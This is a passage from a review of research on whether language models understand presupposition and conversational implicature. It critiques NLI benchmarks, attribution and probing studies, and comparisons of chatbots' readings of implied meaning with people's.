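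Negation may explain why so many "contradiction" answers did not change. A quarter of the hypotheses have the form "Rose doesn't have a drawing". A model that links "not" with contradiction would still label these hypotheses contradictions when the premise no longer mentions the drawing. This is a guess, because Kabbara and Cheung do not break the answers down by hypothesis, but if it is correct, their broader conclusion about cues is partly right. They also give no breakdown for RoBERTa, whose larger drop may well have a different cause.

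The same objection applies to the name edit. It turns "Jo's cat" into somebody else's cat, which is essentially what IMPPRES already does with "Amy has a cat". BERT scores 26.3% after the edit, not far below its 31.5% on the original neutral pairs, so most of the apparent drop from 70.6% comes from removing the entailments and contradictions, on which BERT had done well. The low score is still a failure, since a model that understood possession would distinguish between different owners.

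Some of the new labels may also be wrong. Kabbara and Cheung labelled a pair neutral whenever they replaced a name, reasoning that the two sentences were now about different people. But if "It is Donna who studied" becomes "It is Emma who studied", it still follows that someone studied. BERT scored only 15.8% on the "It is … who" items, and some of the answers marked wrong may therefore have been correct.

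Halving the premise raised accuracy in 13 of the 18 comparisons (nine sets and two models). This is strange if the models were reasoning from the premise, because the cut often removes the words that create the presupposition. It makes more sense if a shorter premise leads them to answer "neutral", the most common label, more often. The shuffling result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because most people could guess from the words "Rose's" and "drawing" in any order that Rose has a drawing.

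### What single words reveal

Kabbara and Cheung also drew 100 items from each set and looked for words associated with BERT's right or wrong answers. Among the "It is … who" items about existence, BERT was right on 100% of those with "no one" in the hypothesis and on 52.8% of the rest. They took this as a sign that BERT was using "no one" as a cue for contradiction.

The model may have been treating "no one" as a cue for contradiction, but these items can't show whether it was. In this set, "no one" appears in hypotheses that deny the presupposition, such as "No one talked about Cheryl" after "It is Helen that talked about Cheryl". "Contradiction" is the right answer to those, so a model that understood the sentences would also score 100%. A better test would put "no one" in a hypothesis that does not contradict its premise.

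The samples are also small. Judging by the percentages, about 28 of the 100 items contained "no one" and 72 did not, so the 52.8% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The group without "no one" also includes the neutral items, on which BERT was weak anyway.

The evidence is stronger where a cue predicts particular mistakes. In the change-of-state set, some hypotheses repeat the premise's verb, as in "Rene might have hidden" and "Rene hid". BERT wrongly answered "entailment" to 85% of these. In the embedded-question set, it answered "entailment" to 96% of the items whose hypothesis repeated a phrase from the premise, but its accuracy on them was only 72.5%. One would expect both results if BERT relied on the word-overlap shortcut.

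The frame "If …, it's okay" is a less convincing cue. It coincided with wrong "neutral" answers in the change-of-state set and wrong "entailment" answers in a set about possession. BERT can't have had a fixed response to the frame, so something else in the sentences must have affected its answers.

### What people answer

IMPPRES takes its labels from linguistic theory and did not check them against people's judgements. *PROPRES* (Asami and Sugawara, 2023) did so for 900 of the presupposition items. In plain statements, people gave the expected answer over 87% of the time for most triggers, but only 66% of the time for changes of state. For example, "Omar is hiding Ben" is supposed to presuppose that Ben was out in the open, but he may have been somewhere else out of sight. Problems with the items therefore partly explain BERT's 30.4% on the change-of-state set.

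In *PUB*, Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) turned IMPPRES items into multiple-choice questions and found even weaker agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, people's answers agreed with the labels at 0.40 for implicature and 0.57 for a mixture of presupposition items from IMPPRES and another test set, NOPE. The evaluators were graduates without special training in linguistics. The implicature result is unsurprising because the logical and pragmatic readings are both defensible.

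Asami and Sugawara also wrote 12,000 new pairs with other triggers, which provide much clearer evidence of a negation cue. The premise "Did the boy cut the tree again?" leaves open whether he did. DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT that was also trained on MNLI, labeled such pairs "neutral" 97.1% of the time when the hypothesis was that he did cut it again, and "contradiction" 97.1% of the time when the hypothesis was that he did not. A question does not contradict either answer to it, so the word "not" seems to have prompted the "contradiction" label. People chose "neutral" only about half the time on these items, perhaps because it is odd to ask what follows from a question.

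*NOPE* (Parrish, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models do better on ordinary language. It includes 1,279 passages containing presupposition triggers, a version of each with negation added or removed, and people's ratings of how likely the presupposition was to be true. It also includes 200 presuppositions changed slightly so that they no longer follow from the passage. For "Women from both sides of town formed a mothers group", the altered hypothesis is that the town has three sides. RoBERTa and DeBERTa did only a little worse on these, so word overlap cannot have been their main basis for answering.

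Both models had trouble with exceptions. When people thought the presupposition survived negation, the models were right about 89% of the time. When people thought negation removed the inference, the models were right only about 32% of the time. For example, "Brother S didn't burst into tears" leaves open whether he was already crying softly. On neutral items in general, the models scored 39%. They seem to have learnt that triggers usually come with certain conclusions, but not when the context removes those conclusions.

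This again looks like a bias against answering "neutral", but models trained on MNLI don't always show it. Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, tested whether models distinguish "Larry stopped the car" from "Larry caused the car to stop". The longer version suggests that he did it in an unusual way, perhaps by throwing something onto the road. DeBERTa answered "neutral" to all 188 pairs, RoBERTa to about 89% of them, and BART, another older model, to about 98%. Butnaru and colleagues counted every "neutral" as an error, although it is the right answer on a logical reading.

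Their hypotheses, such as "The chef did this in an unusual or indirect way", add a detail and share few words with the premise, as neutral hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI often do. But most neutral hypotheses in IMPPRES repeat much of the premise. How readily a model answers "neutral" therefore seems to depend on the wording, so the reluctance to answer "neutral" may itself come from surface cues. This would support Kabbara and Cheung's general conclusion, but not their claim that BERT missed the deleted possessive.

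### Newer models

Chat models can also choose "neutral" too often. In *Let's CONFER*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) tested presuppositions in conditionals, which IMPPRES covers only with its "it's OK" frame. "If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up" presupposes that John has a sister, whereas "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter" leaves open whether Guy has one. Without examples, GPT-4o, now an old model, labelled 64% of the pairs correctly. It usually labelled the second kind neutral, but missed many presuppositions of the first kind. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) extends this work by examining which words influence a model's answer.

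In the newest test, Kou, Yang and colleagues (*Entertain, then Cancel*, 2026) gave IMPPRES items to 40 open and seven closed reasoning models. They varied the amount of thinking, which is the text a model writes for itself before it answers. For the implicature items, they asked what the speaker of a sentence such as "Some boys play" believed.

More thinking made most of the models more literal. In 30 of the 40 open models, it reduced the "not all" reading of "some", the "not both" reading of "or", or both. For "some", the pragmatic reading became 28 percentage points less common in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 21 points less common in GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more pragmatic, although Claude's result reversed when the question offered three options instead of yes or no.

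Qwen3-8B's share of "not all" answers rose before it fell. When the researchers stopped the model after 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) of thinking, it chose "not all" 37 points more often than with no thinking. The share dropped below the no-thinking level only after more than 512 tokens. Kou and colleagues conclude that the models first consider the implicature and later cancel it.

This result fits two explanations equally well. The model may have learnt to associate "some" with "not all" and override that association once it checks the strict meaning, or it may have started by considering what else the speaker could have said. The same model gives both readings depending on how long it thinks, so a single score on these items is weak evidence of whether it can draw the inference. The literal reading is not a mistake in itself, although the questions did ask about the speaker's beliefs.

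Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on presuppositions by 22 points on IMPPRES and by 10 points on NOPE, so at least some of the errors it made when answering quickly did not come from a lack of knowledge. But the comparison changes how much a model thinks, not the items, so it can't show whether the model would still answer correctly after edits like Kabbara and Cheung's.

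## Which words drive the model's answer

Editing a sentence can show whether a model's answer depends on the edited part, but researchers have to guess which part matters. Attribution methods avoid this guess by scoring how much each input word contributes to the answer. With presuppositions, these methods might show whether a model relies on the trigger or on something irrelevant.

### Integrated gradients and attention

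Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called integrated gradients. It compares the real input with an uninformative baseline, such as a row of blank tokens. The model represents each as a list of numbers, x for the real input and x′ for the baseline. The method moves from x′ to x in small steps. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how strongly the model's output F responds to a slight change in one of the numbers. The attribution of the i-th number is the distance it travels multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

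IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and F could be the model's score for "entailment". A word's attribution is the sum of the values for all the numbers that represent it, and it is negative if the word counted against the answer. The method uses the whole path because a model that is already certain hardly responds to small changes, even in the word that made it certain. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole difference between the two outputs.

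Attribution scores do not show how the model combined the words. Suppose a is 1 if the premise contains "his wife" and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the hypothesis contains "has a wife" and 0 otherwise. One system scores entailment as a × b, so it needs both phrases. Another uses (a + b)/2, so each phrase adds half a point regardless of the other. When both phrases are present, both systems give a score of 1, and integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each phrase. (For the first system, the integral is ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2.) Removing one phrase would distinguish the systems, because the first score would fall to 0 and the second only to 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

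Attention weights are easier to obtain because the model computes them anyway. A transformer repeatedly updates its representation of each word by mixing in information from other words, in proportions set by these weights. But in *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the definition of explanation, and that such alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Both papers used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that researchers who want to know which input words mattered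 should use a method designed to measure that, such as integrated gradients.

### Does Theo have a wife?

Most people who hear "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" conclude that Theo has a wife. Standard formal theories predict only the weaker presupposition that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem and have not agreed on a solution. On one account, listeners drop the condition when it is irrelevant to the rest of the presupposition, as hating sonnets is to having a wife. In "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit", the condition is relevant, so a listener may conclude only that John has a wetsuit if he dives.

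*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* turns the problem into an NLI task with about 8,500 sentence pairs. It starts from 900 pairs in CONFER, the dataset of conditionals by Azin and colleagues. In each, the premise is a conditional with a possessive or "again" in its main clause, and the hypothesis states the unconditional presupposition. The if-clause supports the presupposition in half of the pairs and has nothing to do with it in the other half. The researchers then edited these pairs to make three further subsets:

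| Subset | Example premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit | John has a wetsuit | entailment |
| Different sentence structure | Sarah believes her friend is upstairs | Sarah has a friend | entailment |
| Different trigger phrase | If Nadia attends conference, she'll never watch Titanic again | Nadia has watched Star Wars | neutral |
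| Different context | If Sarah attends a movie festival, she'll never watch Star Wars again | Sarah has watched Star Wars before | entailment |

Researchers tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both already trained on MNLI, and two small general language models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each. They tested every model before and after one pass through CONFER's training data.

Without that extra training, RoBERTa and DeBERTa answered "entailment" to all 900 original pairs. The study concludes that their answers match people's judgments and not the formal theories, under which every pair would be neutral. But a program that always answers "entailment" would also score 100% on these pairs and on the structure and context edits. Llama scored 74% to 86% on the original pairs, and Gemma scored lower. The prompt for these two models asked whether the hypothesis must always be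 true, so "neutral" was a defensible answer.

The argument therefore rests mainly on the edited trigger phrases, where always answering "entailment" would score zero. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly chose "neutral" for only 24% to 52% of these pairs. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem, and on the "again" pairs it left all four models almost always wrong:

| Model after fine-tuning | Possessive, relevant if-clause | Possessive, irrelevant if-clause | "Again" |
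|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 22% | over 35% | under 4% |
| DeBERTa | under 15% | 0% | under 4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | under 15% | over 80% | under 4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | under 15% | over 35% | under 4% |

Only one annotator checked the edits, and some of the neutral labels are debatable. For example, one edit replaces "his wetsuit" with "his garment", and another replaces Star Wars with "a George Lucas movie", which could well be Star Wars. But no careful reader would conclude from a remark about Titanic that Nadia has seen Star Wars. The researchers made one mild and one drastic edit for each original, so about half of the edited "again" pairs should be drastic. If so, the models got fewer than 8% of the drastic pairs right, even if all their correct answers were on those pairs. This is good evidence that the models did not check whether the trigger phrase matched the hypothesis.

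### A pattern learnt from fine-tuning

The context edits led the fine-tuned models to make the opposite mistake, answering "neutral" to most of the edited "again" pairs, such as the one about the movie festival. Llama got 47% right and the other three less than 15%, although all except Gemma had scored over 80% before fine-tuning. CONFER's training data includes "again" sentences that have a related if-clause and are labelled neutral for reasons specific to those sentences. The researchers think the models learnt from these examples that "again" with a related if-clause means "neutral".

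That explanation also fits the Titanic example. Its if-clause is about a conference, which has nothing to do with films, so the learnt pattern would not apply and the models could fall back on "entailment". A fixed response to "again" could not explain both failures. Retraining the models without the suspect examples would have tested the explanation directly, but the researchers did not do this.

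### What the attributions add

Fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa both scored 99% to 100% on the structure edits. The study also divided the attribution of the trigger words by the average attribution over all words, and this ratio was between 11 and 17 for RoBERTa but below 1 for DeBERTa. The size of RoBERTa's ratio may be partly an artefact, because positive and negative attributions can cancel out and make the average very small. Still, the contrast suggests that two models can reach the same score in different ways.

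It is harder to say which way is better. The study describes RoBERTa as the more robust model, and it did better than DeBERTa on the edited possessives, but it did just as badly on the edited "again" pairs. Llama did best on one group of possessives, although its attributions varied a lot.

The researchers changed the trigger phrase and found that the attributions did not change significantly, which they take as confirmation that the models use the trigger's position and not its meaning. But a model that understood the sentence would also need the trigger phrase, since "Titanic" is the word that makes the pair neutral. The evidence of failure is the models' wrong answers, because a high attribution is compatible with either reading.

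The attention results are weaker still. On the "again" pairs with an edited context, attention from the film's name in the hypothesis ("Star Wars") to the context phrase ("attends a movie festival") was lower. One might expect it to be higher if the models had learnt to look for a related if-clause. The result hardly supports that explanation, though it doesn't refute it, since the information could have travelled through other words. Attention also changed on the possessive pairs, where accuracy stayed near 100%. A second measure, attention from the context phrase to the special markers that delimit the input, rose in all four models, but RoBERTa's increase was not significant by the study's threshold.

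Labelling all the original pairs "entailment" also hides differences in how people interpret them. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 120 people read 90 such sentences and rate from 0 to 7 how likely the presupposition was to be true. Ratings averaged about 5.3 for common possessions with relevant conditions, such as a college student's smartphone, and were lower for rare possessions and irrelevant conditions.

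GPT-5 gave a 6 both to the scuba diver's wetsuit and to the wetsuit in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". The researchers suspect that it relied on the possessive "her". Without added context, however, its average rating was higher for irrelevant conditions (6.5) than for relevant ones (5.8). This is the expected pattern if listeners treat a presupposition as unconditional when the condition is irrelevant. People showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they imagined that the condition was true and then judged how likely a diver is to own a wetsuit. If so, their ratings partly measure plausibility, and a model whose ratings differ from theirs is not clearly using a shortcut.

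### Reading and changing internal states

Researchers can also examine the model's internal state between the input and the answer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from that state. If it succeeds, the state contains the information, but the model may not use it. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Attribution scores only the input words, so it cannot provide this kind of evidence.

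Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, applied both methods to questions with a hidden requirement. A well-known example is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. The question takes for granted that there is a car to wash, but the requirement to bring it isn't an implicature. They wrote several versions of 100 such scenarios, including one that removed the requirement and one that stated it outright.

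The version without the requirement matters for the same reason as the neutral pairs about Nadia. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88.6% of the original questions correctly, but only 60.4% when the requirement was removed. Some of its correct answers may therefore have come from a tendency to choose the option that would satisfy a requirement, whether or not there is one.

Li and colleagues trained probes on two open models to tell the original questions from versions without the requirement. The probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The team concludes that both models represent the requirement. That may be too strong, since the two versions differ in wording and a probe could pick up patterns in how the team wrote them, much as a hypothesis-only classifier does.

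The patching experiment is more informative. The team took the internal state at the last word of the version that stated the requirement and copied it into the run on the original question. They measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the shortcut answer:

| | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original question | 1.40 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, requirement removed | 1.66 | 0.82 |
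| GPT-OSS-20B, original question | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, requirement removed | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In Qwen3-14B, patching the original question multiplied the odds of the right answer over the shortcut by e^6.38, or about 590. The copied state had only a small effect when the requirement was gone. This suggests that it did not simply carry over the other run's answer, because that should have pushed the model strongly towards that answer there too.

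Patching had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. The team takes this to mean that the model contains the information but does not use it to produce its answer. However, they changed only one layer and acknowledge that changing several might have had an effect. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns more generally that patching results depend on the prompts, the part of the model replaced and the measure of success. A positive result shows that a state contributes to the answer in one set-up, but not how the model works as a whole.

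Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used probes to study a question closer to Grice's, whether models register what a speaker intends. The study used messages whose sender wants something either recognised or evaluated. For example, a person might share a finished project for recognition, and the model responds by criticising the code. Probes could identify the sender's intention in six models, although the models' replies often did not reflect it. A bad reply therefore does not prove that a model failed to register what the speaker meant. A successful probe is also not enough to show that a good reply depended on registering it.

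Evidence from inside models about scalar implicature itself is still limited. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) shifted four open models' internal representations of sentences such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" along a direction calculated from the difference between "not all" and "all" sentences. After the shift, the "some" sentences were more often closer to their "not all" versions than to their "all" versions. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the shift is towards "not all". Cho did not feed the shifted representations back into the models, so the experiment cannot show whether the shift would change an answer.

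When Cho varied the size of the shift to match how readily people draw each implicature, the results followed the same order. This is weak evidence that the models themselves represent such differences, because Cho built them into the experiment.

Kou and colleagues also looked for Qwen3-8B's shift from "not all" to the literal reading within individual reasoning texts. They cut each finished text at various points and made the model answer from what remained. In about two thirds of the texts, the model answered "not all" after at least one early cut, but its final answer was literal. The cuts show roughly when the answer changes but, as Kou and colleagues note, not which internal mechanism changes it.

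## Comparing chatbots' readings of implied meaning with people's

Many implicatures do not depend on a particular word such as "some". If Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers "I have to work", Juan turns down the invitation without using any word that means "no". Since 2022, researchers have tested chat models on such exchanges, usually by offering a few possible readings and comparing the model's choice with people's. Some models now choose as well as people do, but it is less clear that they reach their answers in the same way, partly because the tests use fixed items, many of them public, and offer only a few answers.

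### Yes or no

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, took 600 exchanges from a published collection. Each consists of a question and an indirect reply that means either yes or no. The team turned each exchange into a sentence ending in "which means no" and a second one ending in "which means yes", and calculated how probable the model found each. If Juan's reply means no, the model is right when

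P(exchange + "which means no") > P(exchange + "which means yes").

The two sentences differ in one word, so their length and subject cannot affect the comparison. The method is also lenient, because "no" only has to be more probable than "yes", not the most probable word. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available, the team used their written answers instead. It tried six wordings of every item and had five people judge each one. People were right 86.2% of the time on average.

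The models, all of them now old, differed mainly by how their developers had trained them after the initial training on text:

| Further training | Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Dialogue | BlenderBot | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Many tasks, one instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Many tasks, a new instruction for each example | Cohere command | 60.2% | 75.4% |
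| Many tasks, a new instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

GPT-4 reached 86.5% when the five examples included written reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that giving each training example its own instruction matters most. OpenAI had not published how it trained its models, so the best evidence for this is a comparison of two Cohere models. Cohere made its command model by training its base model further. With five examples, the base model scored 65.1%, ten points lower than the command model.

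The command model's score also rose from 60.2% to 72.8% after a single example. One example can hardly teach a model to interpret speakers, and examples with random labels worked just as well. The examples must mainly have shown the model what form its answer should take, so its score without them understated its ability.

### What a cue can achieve with two answers

A two-way choice can also make a model look better than it is, because guessing scores 50% on average. In *PRIME*, Oram, Padole and colleagues (2025) had small models judge whether one speaker agreed with another, as half of the replies did. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 50% without recognising a single agreement, evidently by answering "disagree" every time. Something similar may have happened in the study by Ruis and colleagues. With five examples, BlenderBot scored 53.3% and T0 scored 47.0%, and neither score changed much with the wording.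 The two scores add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one model nearly always said "yes" and the other "no".

A cue that applies to only some of the items can raise the score further, as "not" could in Niven and Kao's test of arguments. If a cue applies to 40% of the items and is right 80% of the time, a model that follows it and guesses on the rest would score 62%. That is slightly higher than the score of any model trained only on text and tested without examples. Even a cue that was always right would have to apply to 64% of the items for such a strategy to reach GPT-4's 82%. Ruis and colleagues checked their items for words that give away the answer and found none, so a single word is very unlikely to explain GPT-4's result.

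It is harder to rule out that models rely on the general tone of a reply. In one item, a speaker asks "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" and another replies "You can't rely on it". The intended answer is yes, since there is a bus. Given five examples, GPT-4 got this item wrong in all six wordings, as a model would if it took a negative reply to mean "no". It got five of the six right when it reasoned in writing first. But a person might also hear the reply as advice to find another way to the station, and relying on tone would fail on other items in the collection. For example, "It turned out to be a blessing in disguise" sounds cheerful but means "no" as an answer to "Are you sad about losing your job?"

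Ruis and colleagues also sorted some of the items by how much they depend on context. In 47 of them, the reply means much the same in any situation, as when someone asks "You know all these people?" and hears "Some." In 94 others, the listener needs to know something about the situation. For example, "I've gotta get up early" turns down a nightcap only because drinking late makes it hard to get up early. Models often did worse on the context-dependent items, and for GPT-4 the gap stayed large however many examples it was given. GPT-4's lead over Cohere's command model came mostly from the replies that need no context, and the two did about equally well on the others. One would expect this if GPT-4 had mainly learnt more conventional pairings, such as "some" with "not all". However, people also found the context-dependent items harder, so the gap alone is not a sign of a shortcut.

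A yes-or-no answer also covers only part of what a speaker conveys. When Esther asks to borrow a stapler and Juan says "Here's the key to my office", the answer is yes, but Esther can also conclude that the stapler is in the office and that the office is locked. A model can be marked correct for answering "yes" without inferring either of these facts.

### Literal readings and distractors

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, designed their test so that wrong answers would be informative too. It covers polite lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, jokes, replies that openly break one of Grice's maxims, and whether two sentences form a coherent story. In one item, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full garbage bag and asks "Are you going out?" The options are:

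| What she wants | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Nate to take the garbage out | intended |
| To know Nate's plans | literal |
| Nate to bring friends over | distractor |
| Nate to spend more time with the family | distractor |

The team compared the probabilities that each model gave to the option numbers, and shuffled the options five times so that a preference for one number could not help the model. They compared the models' answers with those of 374 people.

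Models with fewer than a billion parameters did no better than chance. The two best, Flan-T5 XL and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to people on some tasks but had trouble with irony, jokes and broken conversational maxims. Text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline only 55% of the time. When people were wrong, they usually chose the literal reading rather than a distractor. Text-davinci-002 followed the same pattern but chose the literal reading more often than people did, and some smaller models chose it more often than the intended one.

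Hu and colleagues regard this as a human-like pattern of errors. It does rule out the crude shortcut of choosing options that share words with the story, because some distractors repeat those words and a model using that shortcut would have chosen them often. But the literal option tends to resemble the utterance. In another item, Jane avoids a question about a man by saying "The latte is unbelievable here", and the literal option is that Jane thinks the latte is the best in town. A listener who misses the hint would choose that option, and so would a model that matches options to the utterance.

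The literal option is also never the correct answer. A model that had learnt to avoid literal readings would never be marked wrong for doing so, because there is no version of the story in which Nate's wife merely wants to know his plans.

### Removing or scrambling the story

Hu and colleagues next removed the stories and gave the three best models and 30 new participants only the utterance, the question and the options. Both models and people lost the most accuracy on irony, followed by polite lies and broken maxims, and much less on metaphors and indirect requests. This makes sense, because "Oh, it is so pleasant here" reads as ironic only if one knows that the speaker's children are fighting in the back of the car, whereas "I am getting cold" often works as a request without any story.

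The result shows that the models used the stories, but could answer correctly without them in roughly the same cases as people. Few partial-input tests include a comparison with people, and without it the high scores on metaphors might have looked like a dataset artefact.

Hu and colleagues also shuffled the sentences or the words of each story. The models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor, which suggests that much of what they took from the stories did not depend on word order. The team expected shuffled words to disrupt people but did not test this. People might still guess the answer from words such as "kids" and "fighting", as with Kabbara and Cheung's shuffled sentences, so the result is only weak evidence that models and people differ.

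Models and people also tended to do well on the same items, most clearly for indirect requests, irony, broken maxims and metaphors. That may be because some stories contain obvious hints, such as a statement that a character becomes angry. Such a hint would help both a reader who thinks about the character's state of mind and a model that has learnt which words go with sarcasm.

How researchers read off the answer matters too. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, scored the same items in five ways:

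- by the answer the model wrote freely
- by the probability of each option's full wording
- by the probability of its label
- by the model's rating of it on a five-point scale
- by how similar the model's internal representations of the story and the option were.

No method was best throughout. For text-davinci-002, each of the first three gave the highest accuracy on some phenomena. A researcher who tried several methods and reported the best result could therefore make a model look more human than it is. The similarity method, which picks the option closest in meaning to the text, is almost a pure test of association, and it generally did poorly. Sharing a topic with the text is therefore not enough to identify the right answer, although larger models could have learnt much more specific associations.

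### A Chinese sitcom

Yue, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, used longer and less tidy material. They took 200 dialogues, averaging about seven turns, from the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman* and wrote an intended reading, a literal reading and two distractors for one line in each. Ten native speakers, who answered 32 of the questions, were right 93.1% of the time. The eight models ranged from chance to slightly above that:

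| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.0% |
| CausalLM | 78.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.0% |
| BLOOMZ | 52.5% |
| OpenBuddy | 42.5% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2 | 41.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 24.0% |

Text-davinci-002 had scored above 60% on the items used by Hu and colleagues. Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to the harder material, but the change of language could also explain it. The models also made different kinds of errors. OpenAI's models chose the literal reading less often with each generation, and GPT-4 rarely did. OpenBuddy and Chinese-Alpaca-2 more often chose the distractors, which mention things from the dialogue, so word association is a more natural explanation for their mistakes than a preference for literal readings.

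The team then had five of the models explain 32 of the lines in their own words, and 15 linguistics students rated the explanations from 1 to 5. CausalLM had beaten GPT-3.5-Turbo by more than 20 points when choosing among four interpretations, but its explanations scored only 2.33 for being reasonable, against 3.17 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 scored highest, at 4.24. CausalLM often slipped into English, which may have irritated the raters and lowered its score, although they rated fluency separately. Recognising a good interpretation among four seems to be easier than producing one.

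Other results support the same conclusion. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) describes a Korean study in which models had more trouble with Grice's maxim of relevance than with his maxim of truthfulness when they chose among options, but less when they answered freely. *MultiPragEval* (2024) included questions for which none of the offered interpretations was correct, and the weaker models' scores dropped sharply on these. A model that picks the least bad option, as people sometimes do in exams, would fail in this way.

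### Results from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the items from Hu and colleagues were becoming too easy. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested GPT-4o, phi-4 and several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on five of the seven phenomena. When the prompt summarised Grice's theory, GPT-4o scored higher than people and phi-4 matched them. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o had nearly reached the highest achievable score, because some of the items it still missed may not have a definite answer.

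Other prompts only named a theory. Naming an invented one, "Distance Primacy Pragmatics", often helped more than mentioning Grice. No prompt about an invented or unrelated theory did as well as the full summaries of real ones, so the content of the summaries probably mattered. But part of the gain could come from merely hinting at a hidden meaning, which on these items amounts to telling the model that the literal option is wrong.

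The most recent comparison is by Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*. It combines items from Hu and colleagues, the yes-or-no exchanges used by Ruis and colleagues, Chinese adaptations of both, and new questions about *My Own Swordsman* and the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Ten native speakers of each language answered the sitcom questions. The table averages scores for jokes, irony and broken maxims, the three phenomena that appear in both the written stories and the sitcoms. Guessing would give a score of about 23%.

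| | Written stories, English | Sitcom, English | Sitcom, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 76.7% | 82.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98.6% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.9% | 40.6% | 22.8% |

The models answered with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, and none of them is among the strongest of late 2026. Even so, Gemini did better than people in both languages. All eight models did worse on the sitcoms than on the written stories, which suggests that high scores on short, tidy stories overstate how well a model follows a conversation.

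The weaker models still have the literal bias of earlier chat models. In every sitcom comparison, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. The shares were 54% for models and 45% for people on English irony, and 76% and 15% on Chinese irony, although people made only about 20 errors on Chinese irony. Gemini made only 18 errors across all the Chinese sitcom questions, and few of those were literal readings.

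Asking the models to consider what the speaker thought or wanted reduced the share of errors that were literal readings, while asking them to think step by step raised it slightly. Similarly, Kou and colleagues found that most models read "some" more literally after more thinking. Cao and colleagues note that the drop in literal errors was partly a shift to other wrong readings, so a model can avoid the literal interpretation without finding the intended one. The most successful wording asked for what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning", which again helps a model rule out the literal option.

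On the yes-or-no exchanges, Gemini scored 85.8% in English, about the same as people in the original study. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 65.8%, far below GPT-4's score from 2023 and below the 75.1% scored by Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. On the Chinese versions, DeepSeek scored 76.7%. Its other results suggest that it understands indirect answers much better than its English score indicates. The answer format more likely explains the low score, since the models had to reply with only an option number.

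### Similar processing or familiar items

Newer models may also have seen the questions, and even the answers, in their training data, which could have affected their scores. The yes-or-no collection dates from 2020, Ruis and colleagues put their version online, and the items from Hu and colleagues are public too.

The new materials partly test whether the models had memorised the English items. If Gemini had memorised them, it should do worse on adaptations with different names and idioms, but its average on the written items fell only from 97.5% in English to 94.7% in Chinese. Memory for exact wording therefore cannot explain much of its success, although a model might carry a remembered answer from one language to another. DeepSeek's poor score on the English exchanges is also evidence against simple recall, at least for that model.

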